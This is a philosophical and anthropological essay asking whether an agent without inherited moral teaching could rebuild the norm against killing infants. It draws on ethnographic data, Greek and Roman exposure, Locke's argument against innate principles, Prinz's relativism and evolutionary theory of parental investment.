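# Could an agent with no inherited morality work out that killing infants is wrong?

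## What the agent lacks and what it would have to rebuild

Most people today think killing a baby is plainly wrong, and most of them were taught this by parents, teachers, priests or the law long before they could have worked it out themselves. Moral philosophers have argued for centuries over how far the conviction depends on that teaching, and anthropologists, biologists and psychologists have since taken up parts of the dispute. The question is whether an agent, or a whole society, would arrive at "do not kill infants" again if it lost every moral precept it had inherited but kept everything else.

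Infanticide is the killing of a child in its first year, by an act or by deliberate neglect. The prohibition is the norm that nobody, including a parent, may kill an infant. An uninformed agent is one that nobody has taught any moral precepts, though it may have other knowledge and feelings. Whether it could work out the prohibition depends on what it knows and feels, because a person with strong feelings about babies starts from a very different place than a flawless logician with no feelings.

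### Five kinds of uninformed agent

A child raised without moral precepts would still have a human body and human emotions, and psychologists disagree about how much morality comes with them. Bloom recalls in *The Moral Life of Babies* (2010) that Freud, Piaget and Kohlberg all thought people begin life as amoral animals whom parents and society must civilise. His own work is part of newer research on whether babies are born with some moral notions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on moral development, constructivists in developmental psychology hold that children's moral views are neither preprogrammed from birth nor copied from their parents. If they are right, a child whose parents taught no morality would lose less than one might expect. But a child who grew up entirely alone would have nobody to expect anything of, and so no use for a rule about how others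 should behave.

A society of untaught humans does not have that limitation. Its members raise children side by side, watch one another, quarrel and gossip, so they would very likely have rules before long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) reviews experiments in which young children inferred a rule from seeing an action once, and others in which children left to themselves made up norms and taught them to newcomers. Those children had grown up among people who make and enforce rules, so the experiments are weaker evidence about a society that starts without rules. They also don't show which rules such a society would make.

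In social-contract theories, contractors are the imagined parties whose agreement determines the moral rules. They have interests, reason well and usually know the general facts of human life. The theorist gives them no moral beliefs, because their agreement is meant to settle which moral rules are correct, and any moral beliefs they started with would reappear in the rules they agreed on.

A reasoner without human emotions may have no emotions or quite different ones. *Is Morality Given?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a dialogue between two invented speakers, neither of whom, Yudkowsky says, represents his own position. One speaker imagines a species descended from cannibals whose members take oaths very seriously and think killing is fun, and supposes that no fact or argument would ever persuade them that murder is wrong. The other doubts that such a species is possible, and Yudkowsky stipulates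 it without showing that it could exist.

The remaining agent is a learner that sees only human behaviour and human texts. An example is an AI system built for value learning, the attempt to infer what people value from their behaviour, words or feedback. This learner is uninformed only in a limited sense, since the texts are full of precepts. It encounters "thou shalt not kill" as a fact about what people have written, alongside histories of people killing, and nobody has told it which of the two to follow.

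| Agent | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human raised without precepts | Human emotions, ordinary reasoning, some readiness to pick up rules | Instruction in right and wrong; companions, if it grows up alone |
| Society of such humans | The same, plus a shared life and the power to blame and punish | Inherited rules and traditions |
| Contractors | Interests, sound reasoning, general knowledge | Moral beliefs; in some theories, any concern for one another |
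| Reasoner without human emotions | Logic, facts, aims of its own | Tenderness towards infants, guilt, sympathy |
| Learner from human evidence | A large record of what people do and write | Human feelings; instruction about which parts of the record to follow |

### Practice, inclination and norm

If all the mothers in a village carry their babies on their backs while they work, that is a practice, a regularity in what people do. A newcomer who puts her baby in a basket may get curious looks, but nobody reproaches her. An adult who feels a pull to pick up a crying newborn has an inclination, a tendency to feel or act in some way. The pull can be very strong without involving any thought about what anyone else must do. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they blame or punish anyone who breaks it. The village has a norm if the neighbours expect every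 mother to feed her baby and shun a mother who lets hers starve.

Whether people kill infants can differ from whether they have a norm against it. A village where nobody has ever killed a baby may have no prohibition, because every parent there happens to dote on every child and the idea has never come up. Another village may have the prohibition, though people often break it in secret and bitterly blame anyone who is found out. We can tell which village has the norm by how people respond when somebody kills a child or wants to, not by how many infants are killed.

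Humans easily come to treat a common practice as a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on norms describes studies in the United States and China in which children and adults learned that some behaviour was common in a group and then judged members who behaved differently more harshly. This tendency does not by itself protect infants. If a village commonly practised exposure, leaving newborns in the open to die or be taken in by strangers, its members might come to think less of a mother who refused.

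Research on chimpanzees illustrates how hard it can be to tell an inclination from a norm. In *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015) reasoned that a norm can be detected when someone breaks it, because even uninvolved bystanders react. They showed chimpanzees videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant. The viewers looked far longer at these scenes than at videos of nut cracking, a monkey hunt, or displays and aggression among adult males. But looking longer does not show that they blamed the attacker. Sceptics about animal norms point out that controlled experiments have produced little evidence that chimpanzees punish wrongs done to others. Some philosophers reply that any pattern of conduct a group maintains by social pressure should count as a norm, whatever the animals think. On that looser definition, a society could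 prohibit killing infants without any member ever having formulated the prohibition.

### Three tests of reconstruction

Testing separately for the content, scope and authority of the rebuilt prohibition would reveal more than a single verdict on whether it has come back. Philosophers attribute many features to morality. Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, divides the main ones into formal features, such as applying universally and overriding other considerations, and material features, which concern benefit and harm. He finds that writers assume different mixtures of the two, which undermines their arguments about what morality contains and why it has force. Separate tests avoid some of this problem.

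The content test is whether there is a rule. A society passes if it has any norm against killing infants, however patchy. A solitary human who would never harm a baby because the thought is unbearable does not pass, since that feeling is only about their own conduct and they have no view about anyone else's.

The scope test concerns whom the rule binds and whom it protects. A rule with full scope binds parents as well as strangers, applies from birth, and covers infants who are sick, disabled or unwanted. A rule against killing a neighbour's baby may protect little more than the neighbour's claim to it. A rule that applies only once a child is named allows neonaticide, the killing of a newborn within about a day of birth. Unwanted infants are the hardest case, because they are securely protected only if infants have moral standing, meaning that others owe them consideration for their own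 sake and not just because some adult values them.

Full scope is a demanding standard even for people with an ordinary moral upbringing. McMahan, in *Infanticide* (2007), draws on the philosopher Peter Singer to describe "selective non-treatment", in which those responsible for certain newborns with defects deliberately let them die when they could save them. He says the practice has wide support, and that infants with Down syndrome have often gone without treatment for another condition that doctors could easily have remedied. He thinks many people would accept letting such an infant die, though not killing it, but would accept neither for a six-year-old with the same two conditions.

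This is a philosopher's reading of common opinion, not a survey, and opinion may have changed since he wrote. But infanticide as defined above includes deliberate neglect, so if McMahan is even roughly right, many people who consider themselves firm opponents of infanticide accept a narrower rule than the full prohibition. We should not fault an uninformed agent too heavily for failing to rebuild a rule that informed people accept only in part.

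The authority test is whether people think the rule binds them whatever their interests. A woman who gives birth alone might be able to bury the child without anyone ever knowing. If she has kept the rule only to avoid reproach, she then has no reason to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on norms calls this kind of motivation instrumental, meaning that people stop complying once the reward or penalty is gone. On the rival account, people who have internalised a norm want to follow it, and to see others follow it, for its own sake. They may still give in to temptation, like the entry's diner who feels the pull of the rule that one should leave a 20% tip but keeps the money. A society whose members sometimes kill infants and believe that they did wrong therefore passes the authority test, because the test concerns what people think the rule requires of them, not how well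 they obey it.

The standard comes from a particular conception of morality. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* describes morality as a code for everyone who can understand it and govern their behaviour by it, and one that nobody should violate for non-moral reasons. Psychologists in the tradition of Elliot Turiel add that people judge moral rules to hold independently of any authority figure, so that no chief or teacher could cancel them. (The "authority" in the test's name is that of the rule itself, not of a person who issues it.) Other researchers have argued that this way of judging exists only in certain cultures, and the philosopher Edouard Machery regards the practice of separating moral norms from other norms as a recent and local invention. If these critics are right, a society could keep every newborn safe and still do badly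 on the authority test, because its members regard the rule protecting infants as a decree of their ancestors that the elders could repeal.

A hypothetical society fines anyone who kills a healthy baby more than ten days old. The rule passes the content test but falls short on scope, because it doesn't protect sick babies or newborns. It fails the authority test completely, because people obey it out of fear of the fine.

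### Why the killing of infants is a good test

Few moral beliefs feel more secure than the belief that killing infants is wrong. When McMahan asked in an earlier book whether infanticide could ever be permissible, a reviewer accused him of harbouring "evil thoughts". McMahan also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who said that anyone prepared to treat the judicial execution of the innocent as an open question "shows a corrupt mind". He accepts that some moral convictions are beyond reasonable doubt, but he denies that the belief that infanticide is never permissible is one of them, mainly because it fits badly with what many of the people who hold it believe about late abortion. The prohibition therefore feels very obvious, even though there is real argument about its limits. If it turned out to depend on teaching, then the fact that a moral belief feels obvious would be poor evidence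 that an untaught agent would share it.

Adults who rob and kill one another invite revenge, which gives even selfish adults a reason to want rules against robbery and murder. An infant cannot retaliate and has nothing to offer in exchange for its safety. A theorist who derives morality from mutual advantage must therefore find another basis for protecting infants, perhaps their parents' attachment or the adults they may become, or admit that the theory does not protect them.

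Theories that start from rights do not automatically protect infants either. Some philosophers hold that a being has a serious right to life only if it has already acquired fairly advanced mental capacities, and several of them accept that this makes infanticide permissible. In *Beyond Infanticide*, Rodger, Blackshaw and Miller argue that these accounts should be rejected because they would also permit harvesting an infant's organs or experimenting on it alive. An agent with no feelings about babies might instead keep the accounts and conclude that those acts are permissible too.

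There is some real-world evidence on this question, because many societies have allowed infanticide in some circumstances. In the seventeenth century, John Locke cited their customs as evidence that no moral rule is inborn. Rudolf von Rohr, Burkart and van Schaik (2010), in *Evolutionary precursors of social norms in chimpanzees*, distinguish social norms that belong to particular cultures from universal ones. The societies that allowed infanticide make it hard to say which kind of norm the prohibition is.

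### Explaining a norm and justifying it

Explaining a norm means saying what led people to hold it, while justifying it means giving reasons to think it correct. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, writes that morality concerns "what is—or is considered to be—right or wrong", and the words between the dashes separate what people consider right or wrong from what is. An anthropologist who reports that a people condemns infanticide is describing what they consider wrong. An outsider can accept the report without taking a position on how anyone should treat a newborn.

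Suppose biologists established that people condemn infanticide because ancestors with protective feelings left more descendants. That would explain the condemnation, but it might not discredit it. Readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue argued over a similar case in the comments. One held that game theory, evolutionary psychology and the spread of ideas completely explain why murder seems wrong to us, so its seeming wrong is no evidence either way about whether it is. Another replied that evolution and experience also explain why we think 5 is prime, yet that belief is sound, because the fact that 5 is prime may be part of the reason everyone who tries to factorise it fails. The comparison helps the defender of morality only if the wrongness of murder can also help cause our belief that it is wrong, and the defender would still have to show how.

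The prohibition on killing infants could therefore return in different ways for different agents. In a society of untaught humans, causes such as natural selection, imitation or punishment might bring it back whether or not it is correct. Contractors and the reasoner without human emotions would need reasons for it, and might reach it by an argument that has never influenced an actual society. What the learner needs depends on its task. It needs only an explanation of people's judgments to predict what they will condemn, but to find out whether they are right it also needs a justification.

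## What societies have done with newborns, and what Locke inferred

Nobody has watched a society start out with no moral rules, so the closest evidence comes from comparing societies that have them. Many peoples have allowed parents to kill a newborn. If every known people had forbidden it, we would have some reason to think that something common to all human beings produces the prohibition. Each of these peoples taught its children its own rules, so we can't infer from their customs what untaught people would do, but we can learn which parts of the prohibition a society can lack and still last for centuries.

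### Counts from the ethnographic files

In 1984 the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reviewed descriptions of 60 societies in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographers' reports. Laughlin (1994), in *Pre- and Perinatal Anthropology III*, reports that they found infanticide in 39 of the 60. For 35 societies, the files also gave enough detail to show the circumstances in which people killed newborns.

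| Circumstance | Societies (of 35) |
|---|---|
| The infant was deformed or ill | 21 |
| The mother had conceived it in adultery | 15 |
| The mother bore twins | 14 |
| The mother was unmarried | 14 |
| It came too soon after a sibling, or the family had too many children | 11 |

The numbers add up to more than 35 because many societies recognised several of these circumstances. Even the most common, deformity or illness, was recorded in only 21 societies, though an ethnographer who recorded one reason may not have asked about others. Daly and Wilson explain the list by natural selection, but readers can accept their counts without accepting that explanation.

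Other researchers used the same archive for narrower questions. In 1977 John Whiting and colleagues looked at 84 societies with enough evidence on infanticide and could establish motives in 72. In 36% of those 72, people killed an infant born too soon after an older sibling, and hunting, gathering and fishing peoples did so more often than peoples who gardened or herded. In 1973 Gary Granzberg could tell for 70 societies whether people killed one or both twins. They did in 18, and in 16 of those a mother who tried to raise two infants at once would have faced serious hardship. That fits the idea that hardship drives the custom, but to test it we also need to know how many mothers faced the same hardship in the 52 societies that spared twins, and Laughlin does not give that number.

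The customs behind these counts could be very specific. Laughlin describes the Tapirapé of central Brazil, who until 1954 allowed a woman no more than three living children, and no more than two of the same sex. They buried any further baby alive immediately after birth. The Mardudjara of Australia rarely killed newborns, but they would smother one in the sand if it was deformed, if it came too soon after the last child, or if the mother was too weak to care for it. The Bariba of Benin could take a breech birth or teeth at birth as a sign of witchcraft, and an elder might beat the child to death.

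### What the counts leave out

A society counts as one of the 39 whether its members killed one newborn in a generation or one in every ten. In *Killing Children*, Daly and Wilson themselves point out that ethnographies often describe the circumstances that make infanticide legitimate but seldom record how often it happens, and that the descriptions in the archive are "terse and often idealized". An informant who tells a visitor "we do not keep twins" may be stating a rule that nobody has applied for forty years.

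We also can't infer from the count how many societies approved of infanticide. Daly and Wilson note the irony that the best figures on infanticide come from modern Western countries, where coroners and police record it because it is a crime. A researcher who coded twentieth-century Canada only for whether parents ever killed infants would list it with the Tapirapé. The reasons that Daly and Wilson tabulated are better evidence of approval, because people who can say when one may kill a newborn probably have a rule about it. Even so, an ethnographer may have mistaken a common excuse for a rule that permitted the killing.

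The 21 societies counted as having no infanticide may never have killed infants, or ethnographers may not have heard about it. Brewis, in *Anthropological Perspectives on Infanticide*, stresses that parents usually act in private and may not tell a visitor afterwards, and that few researchers have set out to study the subject systematically. She thinks infanticide is nearly universal. That is compatible with a count of 65% if ethnographers missed many cases, but infanticide would then be universal in the sense that theft is, which happens everywhere but is not approved everywhere.

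The evidence for deaths by neglect is weaker still, and most of it is circumstantial, anecdotal or second-hand. Brewis recounts a dispute between anthropologists who worked in the same region and reached opposite conclusions. Nancy Scheper-Hughes argued that mothers in the shantytowns of northeastern Brazil, where many children died, held back affection from sickly infants and gave them less care, which helped to kill them. Marilyn Nations and L. A. Rebhun heard mothers speak of dead children in the same flat tone, but took it as a sign of great pain. They thought the mothers stopped seeking cures only for children who were very likely to die anyway. Since trained observers on the spot can disagree about whether neglect is happening, we shouldn't put much weight on a line in an old report that says a tribe lets its weak babies die.

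Even allowing for these doubts, many societies with little contact with one another have recognised circumstances in which parents could kill a newborn. We don't know what share of all societies did, or how many infants died.

### Exposure in Greece and Rome

In 1 BC a man named Hilarion wrote a letter in Greek from Alexandria, in Roman Egypt, to his wife Alis, who seems to have been pregnant. He begged her to take care of their little child and promised to send money as soon as he was paid. He also told her to keep the baby if it was a boy and cast it out if it was a girl. Nothing in the letter suggests that he expected this to shock her.

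Some exposed infants survived because strangers took them in and raised them, often as slaves, and a parent who left a baby in a well-known spot could hope for that. Historians disagree about how many infants were exposed and how many of those died. In 1980 Donald Engels argued that ancient populations already lost so many people to disease that they would have shrunk if they had killed more than a few per cent of their newborn girls for long. William Harris replied that nobody knows ancient birth and death rates well enough to rule out large-scale exposure. The infants whom strangers raised also remained part of the population. Neither side doubts that exposure was common enough for Greek and Roman writers to treat it as an ordinary part of life.

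There were limits on killing newborns, however. *Child murder in the Early Bronze Age* (2020), an archaeological study of a murdered child in Austria, mentions that in ancient Rome parents could lawfully kill a sickly or disabled infant but had to rear all their sons and their first-born daughter. The Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus attributes such a law to Romulus, the city's legendary founder, but he was writing some seven centuries later, so the law may never have been in force. Still, Romans of his time could at least imagine a law that protected some newborns from their parents.

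Opinion was divided too. In the fourth century BC Aristotle recommended a law against rearing deformed children, but he also allowed for places where custom forbade parents to expose a child merely because they had enough children. In the first century AD the Stoic philosopher Musonius Rufus attacked well-off parents who refused to rear later-born children so that the elder ones would inherit more. Both men lived in societies that practised exposure, and neither had a Jewish or Christian upbringing. Evidently a partial prohibition could arise, or survive, in such a society.

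Greeks and Romans both held a ceremony some days after a birth, in which the household publicly accepted the child. In Athens the family carried the baby around the hearth, usually on the fifth or seventh day. Roman parents named a girl on the eighth day and a boy on the ninth. Parents who did not intend to keep a child normally got rid of it before the ceremony.

### How the prohibition came to bind parents

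Jewish writers under Roman rule rejected exposure altogether. Josephus, in the first century, wrote that Jewish law required parents to bring up all their children. The Roman historian Tacitus, who disliked the Jews, wrote that their customs included treating it as wrong to kill a child born after the family had its heirs. He wrote something similar about the Germans, and the geographer Strabo reported that native Egyptians reared every child. Tacitus and Strabo wrote as outsiders, and Tacitus probably wanted to shame his fellow Romans with the example of the Germans. But their remarks suggest that the rule against exposure was not limited to one religion.

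Christians adopted the Jewish rule. The *Didache*, an early manual of Christian conduct, forbids both abortion and killing a newborn. The Qur'an condemned the Arabian custom of burying newborn girls alive. It describes a father who hides from his neighbours because his wife has had a daughter, and who wonders whether to keep her in disgrace or bury her in the dust. Another verse tells parents not to kill their children for fear of poverty, because God will provide for parents and children alike. A third describes the Day of Judgment, when a girl who was buried alive will be asked what offence she was killed for.

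That last verse goes further than a rule about a family's property or its future. The girl herself has been wronged by her own father, and his permission does not make the killing acceptable. In the terms used earlier, the rule has nearly full scope, since it binds parents and protects unwanted infants, and full authority, because God sees even a burial that nobody else sees. People in these traditions learned the rule through insistent teaching, from texts and preachers, which one would not expect if every parent already accepted it.

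Constantine, Rome's first Christian emperor, ordered public help for parents too poor to feed their children, and in 331 he let anyone who took in an abandoned infant keep it, as a free person or as a slave. Killing an infant did not become a capital crime under imperial law until 374. By then emperors had favoured Christianity for about sixty years, although the law may owe something to a wider trend of restricting fathers' powers over their children.

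Laughlin, drawing on the anthropologist Barbara Miller, recounts that in the eighteenth century the British found families in northern India who openly killed baby girls to have a larger proportion of sons. The British banned the practice in 1870 and strictly enforced the ban. A century later Miller still found higher death rates among girls than boys in the region, probably in part because parents fed and cared for their daughters less well. Other researchers found that couples were using amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, to identify and abort female fetuses. The ban made open killing dangerous, but parents could still want sons for the same reasons.

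English law condemns infanticide but has treated the mother as a special case. A statute of 1624 required courts to presume that an unmarried woman who concealed her newborn's death had murdered the child, unless a witness could show that it was born dead. Juries grew reluctant to convict, and Parliament repealed the statute in 1803. In 1922 it created a separate offence of infanticide, which since 1938 has covered a mother who kills her child in its first year while the effects of birth have disturbed the balance of her mind. The court may sentence her as if for manslaughter, whereas a father who smothered the same baby would face a charge of murder. The lesser offence partly excuses the mother but does not permit the killing, so it is not a modern version of exposure.

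### Whose infant, and how old

The most regular feature of these cases is timing. Brewis finds that where a society openly accepts the killing of newborns, it almost always happens within a day or two of birth. Where people may do it later, the limit tends to coincide with a ceremony or stage of growth that makes the child a full member of society. For the Ifaluk of Micronesia and the Bariba, the limit was naming. For the Machigenga of Peru it was the first nursing, and for the !Kung of southern Africa it was the mother's emergence from the birthing hut. In the Admiralty Islands it was the first cooked meal, in the Marshall Islands the first birthday, and among the Ayoreo of South America the point when the child walked or talked. The upper limit seems to be about two years, though there are exceptions.

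Many peoples who killed newborns therefore prohibited killing babies, but only from some point after birth. An Ifaluk adult and a modern doctor might agree that nobody may kill a child and disagree about when a newborn becomes one, which would be a smaller disagreement than it first appears. But the belief that a newborn was not yet a child may not always have come before the killing. Brewis describes a theory that peoples adopted such beliefs to reduce the distress of killing their own offspring. She doubts that the theory explains much, since it treats culture as an afterthought to a decision that parents had already made for material reasons.

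The second regularity is that parents or close relatives usually do the killing. In most other mammals, according to Hrdy and Hausfater (1984), in *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide*, infants are killed mainly by unrelated animals, which eat them or gain food, nest sites or mates by their death. In traditional human societies, the parents usually decide. Laughlin likewise names parents or close relatives as the killers, and *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (2025), a review of ethnographic and historical studies, identifies mothers as the most frequent perpetrators. Among the Yanomamö of Amazonia, the mother usually decided, and her husband had a say mainly when he seriously doubted that the child was his. Among the Netsilik of the Canadian Arctic, the husband or an older relative often decided.

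These facts suggest the hypothesis that nearly every society condemns people who kill another family's infant, but societies differ in how free parents are to kill their own newborn. This would explain why a society can permit neonaticide without becoming indifferent to babies in general.

No survey described here tests this hypothesis. Brewis notes that anthropologists generally use "infanticide" for something parents do, so if a man clubbed his rival's baby to death, an ethnographer would probably file it under murder or feud. The rarity of such killings doesn't prove there is a norm against them, since few people may want to commit them. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to go back to the files and check whether neighbours blamed an outsider who killed a child, and whether they did so on behalf of the child or of its parents.

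Some known cases already narrow the hypothesis. The infants of enemies often had no protection. The philosopher Jesse Prinz observes that some groups forbid attacks on the next hut but encourage attacks on the next village, and a raider who killed a baby there might be praised at home. Religious authorities have killed children too. *Child murder in the Early Bronze Age* names ancient Carthage, early societies of the Ohio Valley and the Inka Empire as the places with the most credible evidence of ritual child sacrifice. Such rites would fit the hypothesis if parents offered their own children, but not if priests or rulers took children from unwilling families. The Bariba elder who killed a child thought to be a witch was also an outsider in a sense, though he and the parents may have shared the belief that made the child seem dangerous.

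With these exceptions, a weaker version is still plausible: within a community, no private person may kill an infant whom its family has accepted. This rule passes the content test but is too narrow in scope, since it may protect only the parents' claim to the child and does not protect a newborn they don't want.

### Locke's argument

Locke used this kind of evidence in *An essay concerning human understanding* against philosophers who believed that God had stamped certain moral rules on every human mind. He called such rules innate practical principles, "practical" because they concern how to act. He chose as his example the rule he thought had the best claim to be innate: "Parents, preserve and cherish your children."

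1. If a moral rule is innate, everybody knows it, and knows that God made it and will punish those who break it.
2. People sometimes break rules they know, but they then show fear or shame. A whole nation would not openly and calmly reject a rule that each of its members knew for certain to be God's law.
3. So if any nation generally allows people to break a rule, that rule is not innate.
4. Greeks and Romans exposed their infants "without pity or remorse", and nobody condemned them for it.
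5. So the rule that parents must preserve their children is not innate, and rules with a weaker claim are not innate either.

Locke's argument depends mostly on the difference between breaking a rule and allowing people to break it. His opponents could say that thieves know theft is wrong, and he agrees. A thief who hides from the watchman shows some awe of the law. But Locke finds it incredible that the thief, the bystanders and the magistrates could all know the law, and know that God is watching, without any of them objecting.

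He also argues from the meaning of "innate". If an innate rule is one that directs everyone's actions, parents who abandon their children show that "preserve your children" is not innate. If an innate rule is one that everyone recognises as true, the rule must first be restated as "it is the duty of parents to preserve their children", because a command is neither true nor false. But nobody can understand a duty, Locke says, without the ideas of a law, a lawmaker and a punishment, so these ideas would have to be innate too. So would the idea of a life after death, since in a country that allows parents to abandon infants the punishment clearly doesn't come in this life. Locke thinks that none of these ideas is innate.

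Locke grants that nature has given people some tendencies, above all a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, and he says the rule about children agrees with most people's natural inclination. He denies only that such inclinations are knowledge of a moral truth. He also believes that moral rules are true and that people can prove them, as they can prove that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. He writes that an innate law differs greatly from a law of nature that we can discover by using our faculties properly. So he might well have expected an uninformed agent to work out the prohibition, provided that it reasoned carefully and came to know that there is a God who makes laws.

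Locke describes the agent in question when he says he would take the claim of innateness more seriously if someone showed that people "untaught by the laws and customs of their country" know they must not expose their children. He thought such rules feel inborn because nurses and parents teach them before a child's memory begins. The grown person can't recall learning them and so concludes that they came from God or nature.

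### Whether the inference holds

Locke's evidence is uneven. He took some of it from travel books, including tales of peoples who fattened their own children to eat, which he repeats with little suspicion. He also overstates the indifference of the Greeks and Romans, given what Aristotle and Musonius wrote. But one society that openly let parents get rid of newborns is enough for the argument, and Hilarion's letter comes from such a society. He mentions getting rid of a newborn to his wife between promising her money and expressing affection.

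It is less clear that such a society had rejected the rule Locke names. Hilarion thought that Alis should preserve and cherish the child they already had, and the Romans whom Dionysius imagined had to rear their sons. It would be more accurate to say that these societies had a narrower rule about preserving children, which excluded some newborns, than that they had none. A defender of innate principles could then propose that the narrower rule is the innate one. Locke could have answered with his complaint that believers in innate principles never list them. If they may add an exception whenever someone finds a nation that doesn't follow the rule, no evidence could count against them.

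Locke's argument is weakest in what it requires of anything innate. He is right that nobody is born knowing a divine law with penalties attached, but an inborn disposition does not require that knowledge, and other motives can override it. Whole nations fast for weeks with everyone's approval, and no one concludes from this that hunger is learned. A disposition can also be conditional, as when people sweat only in hot weather. If humans are born with a tendency to care for infants that weakens when a mother is starving or has no help, we should expect some societies to permit infanticide in those conditions, and their permission would not be evidence that the tendency comes from teaching.

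Some of the ethnography supports this reading. Laughlin reports that people usually thought it essential to kill a newborn quickly, before the mother could become attached to it. The Mardudjara killed the child before its mother had seen its face or heard it cry. If mothers had no inclination to keep their babies, there would be no need to hurry. The anthropologist B. M. Gray, whom Brewis cites, heard parents among the Enga of New Guinea tell stories in which abandoned children came back and forgave them. He took the stories to express unhappiness and a sense of having done wrong. Locke, who supposed that people killed their infants without remorse, had no such stories. But Laughlin also mentions that Tapirapé parents apparently felt no grief when a baby was killed at birth. They may have lacked the inclination to keep the baby, or it may not have had time to develop.

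The theory that people have an inborn tendency to care for children only under certain conditions is hard to refute, which counts against it unless someone states the conditions in advance. Shortage and illness are natural candidates. It is much harder to explain why the tendency would switch off for a baby born feet first, as it did among the Bariba, without bringing in a learned belief about witches.

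Locke considers a related reply, that the principle is innate but custom has worn it away. He answers that if custom can't erase an innate principle, we should find it in everybody, and we don't. If custom can erase it, we should find it most clearly in young children and uneducated people, whom custom has affected least, and Locke says we don't find it there either. This argument works well against a principle that is supposed to be fully formed at birth, but badly against a capacity that matures late, such as the wish to care for a baby of one's own, which we wouldn't expect to find in a two-year-old.

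So Locke's argument fails against inborn inclinations, which he never denied, but does much better against an inborn norm. The exposure of infants is good reason to think that humans are not born believing that parents everywhere must keep every child. Modern theorists who believe in inborn moral principles usually claim something less definite, such as that people are born ready to learn some norms more easily than others, and Locke's examples do not rule that out.

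### Shared values in different circumstances

Prinz (2011), in *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response*, draws a stronger conclusion than Locke from the same differences between societies. Locke thought the rules of morality were true even though nations disagreed about them. Prinz thinks there is no single true morality, and that people with conflicting moral beliefs can all be right relative to their own values. His examples include selective infanticide, cannibalism, blood sports and child marriage. He accepts that there are limits, since a group that discouraged people from raising children would not last long, but he says almost anything is possible within them.

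On Prinz's account, children acquire values through their feelings. Parents threaten a child, withdraw affection or send it to its room until it feels bad about what it has done, and the child also picks up its parents' anger and disgust by watching them. Reasoning can extend these values to new cases but can't create them. If so, people feel horror at infanticide because earlier generations passed the horror on, and an uninformed agent without this training would have no basic value from which to derive the prohibition. His account explains how a society keeps a rule better than how it first got one. The first people to condemn exposing infants can't have learned this from their parents, so Prinz has to find another source for their feelings, perhaps an older sentiment that they extended to newborns.

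Those who believe in an objective morality can reply that societies agree about values far more than it seems, and behave differently because their circumstances or factual beliefs differ. On this view, Inuit families who killed newborns may have loved children as much as anyone, but had too little food in the tundra to keep them all alive. Prinz rejects this reply because he thinks scarcity wouldn't justify the killing. He asks why, if it did, we send donations to destitute children around the world instead of killing them.

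The comparison is weak. People who donate to Oxfam have food to spare, so they can help a starving child without letting another one die. A family with barely enough for the children it already had might not have been able to. Doctors with one ventilator and two patients are a closer comparison, and we don't conclude that they place no value on the life of the patient who goes without. The Tapirapé seem to have faced a similar choice. Laughlin says that they loved and valued children, feared that more of them would mean starvation, and killed some at birth so that others could live.

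If the reply is right that only circumstances divide peoples who share a value, then parents should stop killing infants once they have alternatives. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* attributes a dramatic fall in infanticide in contemporary societies to contraception, abortion and institutions for unwanted children. This fits the reply, although laws and moral teaching changed over the same period and may have contributed. Prinz thinks that when societies come to agree on a moral question, it is usually because one has dominated the other, and the British ban in India is a good example.

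Differences in factual belief explain other cases. Parents who believe that a baby with teeth is a witch who will destroy the household are mistaken about the facts, but they may hold the same view as anyone else about killing in self-defence. Prinz is too quick to say that such beliefs rarely justify the conduct, because this one might come close to justifying it if it were true.

But he is right that the reply can't explain every case. In the Arctic, Laughlin lists scarcity as only one motive for killing Netsilik girls. Men also did it to get rid of another man's child or to assert their authority over the household. Hunger can explain why a family could not feed another baby, but not why an infant might be killed for its mother's adultery, as in 15 of the 35 societies with recorded reasons. A husband there may have had an interest in not feeding a rival's child, but the custom that let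 him act on it placed his claim above the child's life. A society that forbade this would disagree with his about values. The same goes for the Rajputs of northern India, among whom even wealthy, high-ranking clans killed newborn daughters. These clans could have fed them, but a daughter would have cost a dowry and might have had to marry beneath her family's rank.

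## How natural selection shapes parents' care for newborns

Anyone who thinks people have an inborn tendency to care for infants only under certain conditions has to say in advance what those conditions are. Evolutionary biologists have tried to identify them since the 1960s. They begin by asking when a gene that makes an animal help another will become more common, without assuming that the animal knows or cares about genes.

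### Hamilton's rule and the cost of a child

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton argued that natural selection favours helping when

rb > c

The benefit, b, is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help. The cost, c, is the number of offspring the helper loses by giving it. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient has a copy of any given gene in the helper through recent shared descent. It is 1/2 for parent and child or full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, and close to zero for strangers.

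Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own, and her help lets her full sister raise three more. Then rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick she gave up, so a gene for such help will tend to spread. If the two birds are only half-sisters, rb is 0.75 and the gene will tend to die out.

In 1972 the American biologist Robert Trivers applied similar reasoning to parents. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving and reproducing but reduces what the parent can do for its other offspring. Nursing is a clear example in humans. It delays a woman's next pregnancy, and for most of human history women nursed each child for years, so a mother who reared one baby often gave up the chance of another.

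A mother's relatedness to each of her children is 1/2, so it cancels out of the comparison. Selection then favours rearing a child when the gain in that child's chance of survival is greater than the number of later surviving children she forgoes by caring for it. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning.

| Case | Gain in this child's chance of survival | Later surviving children lost | Does selection on the mother favour rearing? |
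|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn in a famine | 0.25 | 0.40 | No |
| The same child at four, if she rears it anyway | 0.80 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Newborn in a good year | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Newborn in a famine, mother near the end of her fertile years | 0.25 | 0.10 | Yes |

The four-year-old passes because it has survived the most dangerous years and its mother has already given most of the care it needs. That past care matters only because she does not have to give it again.

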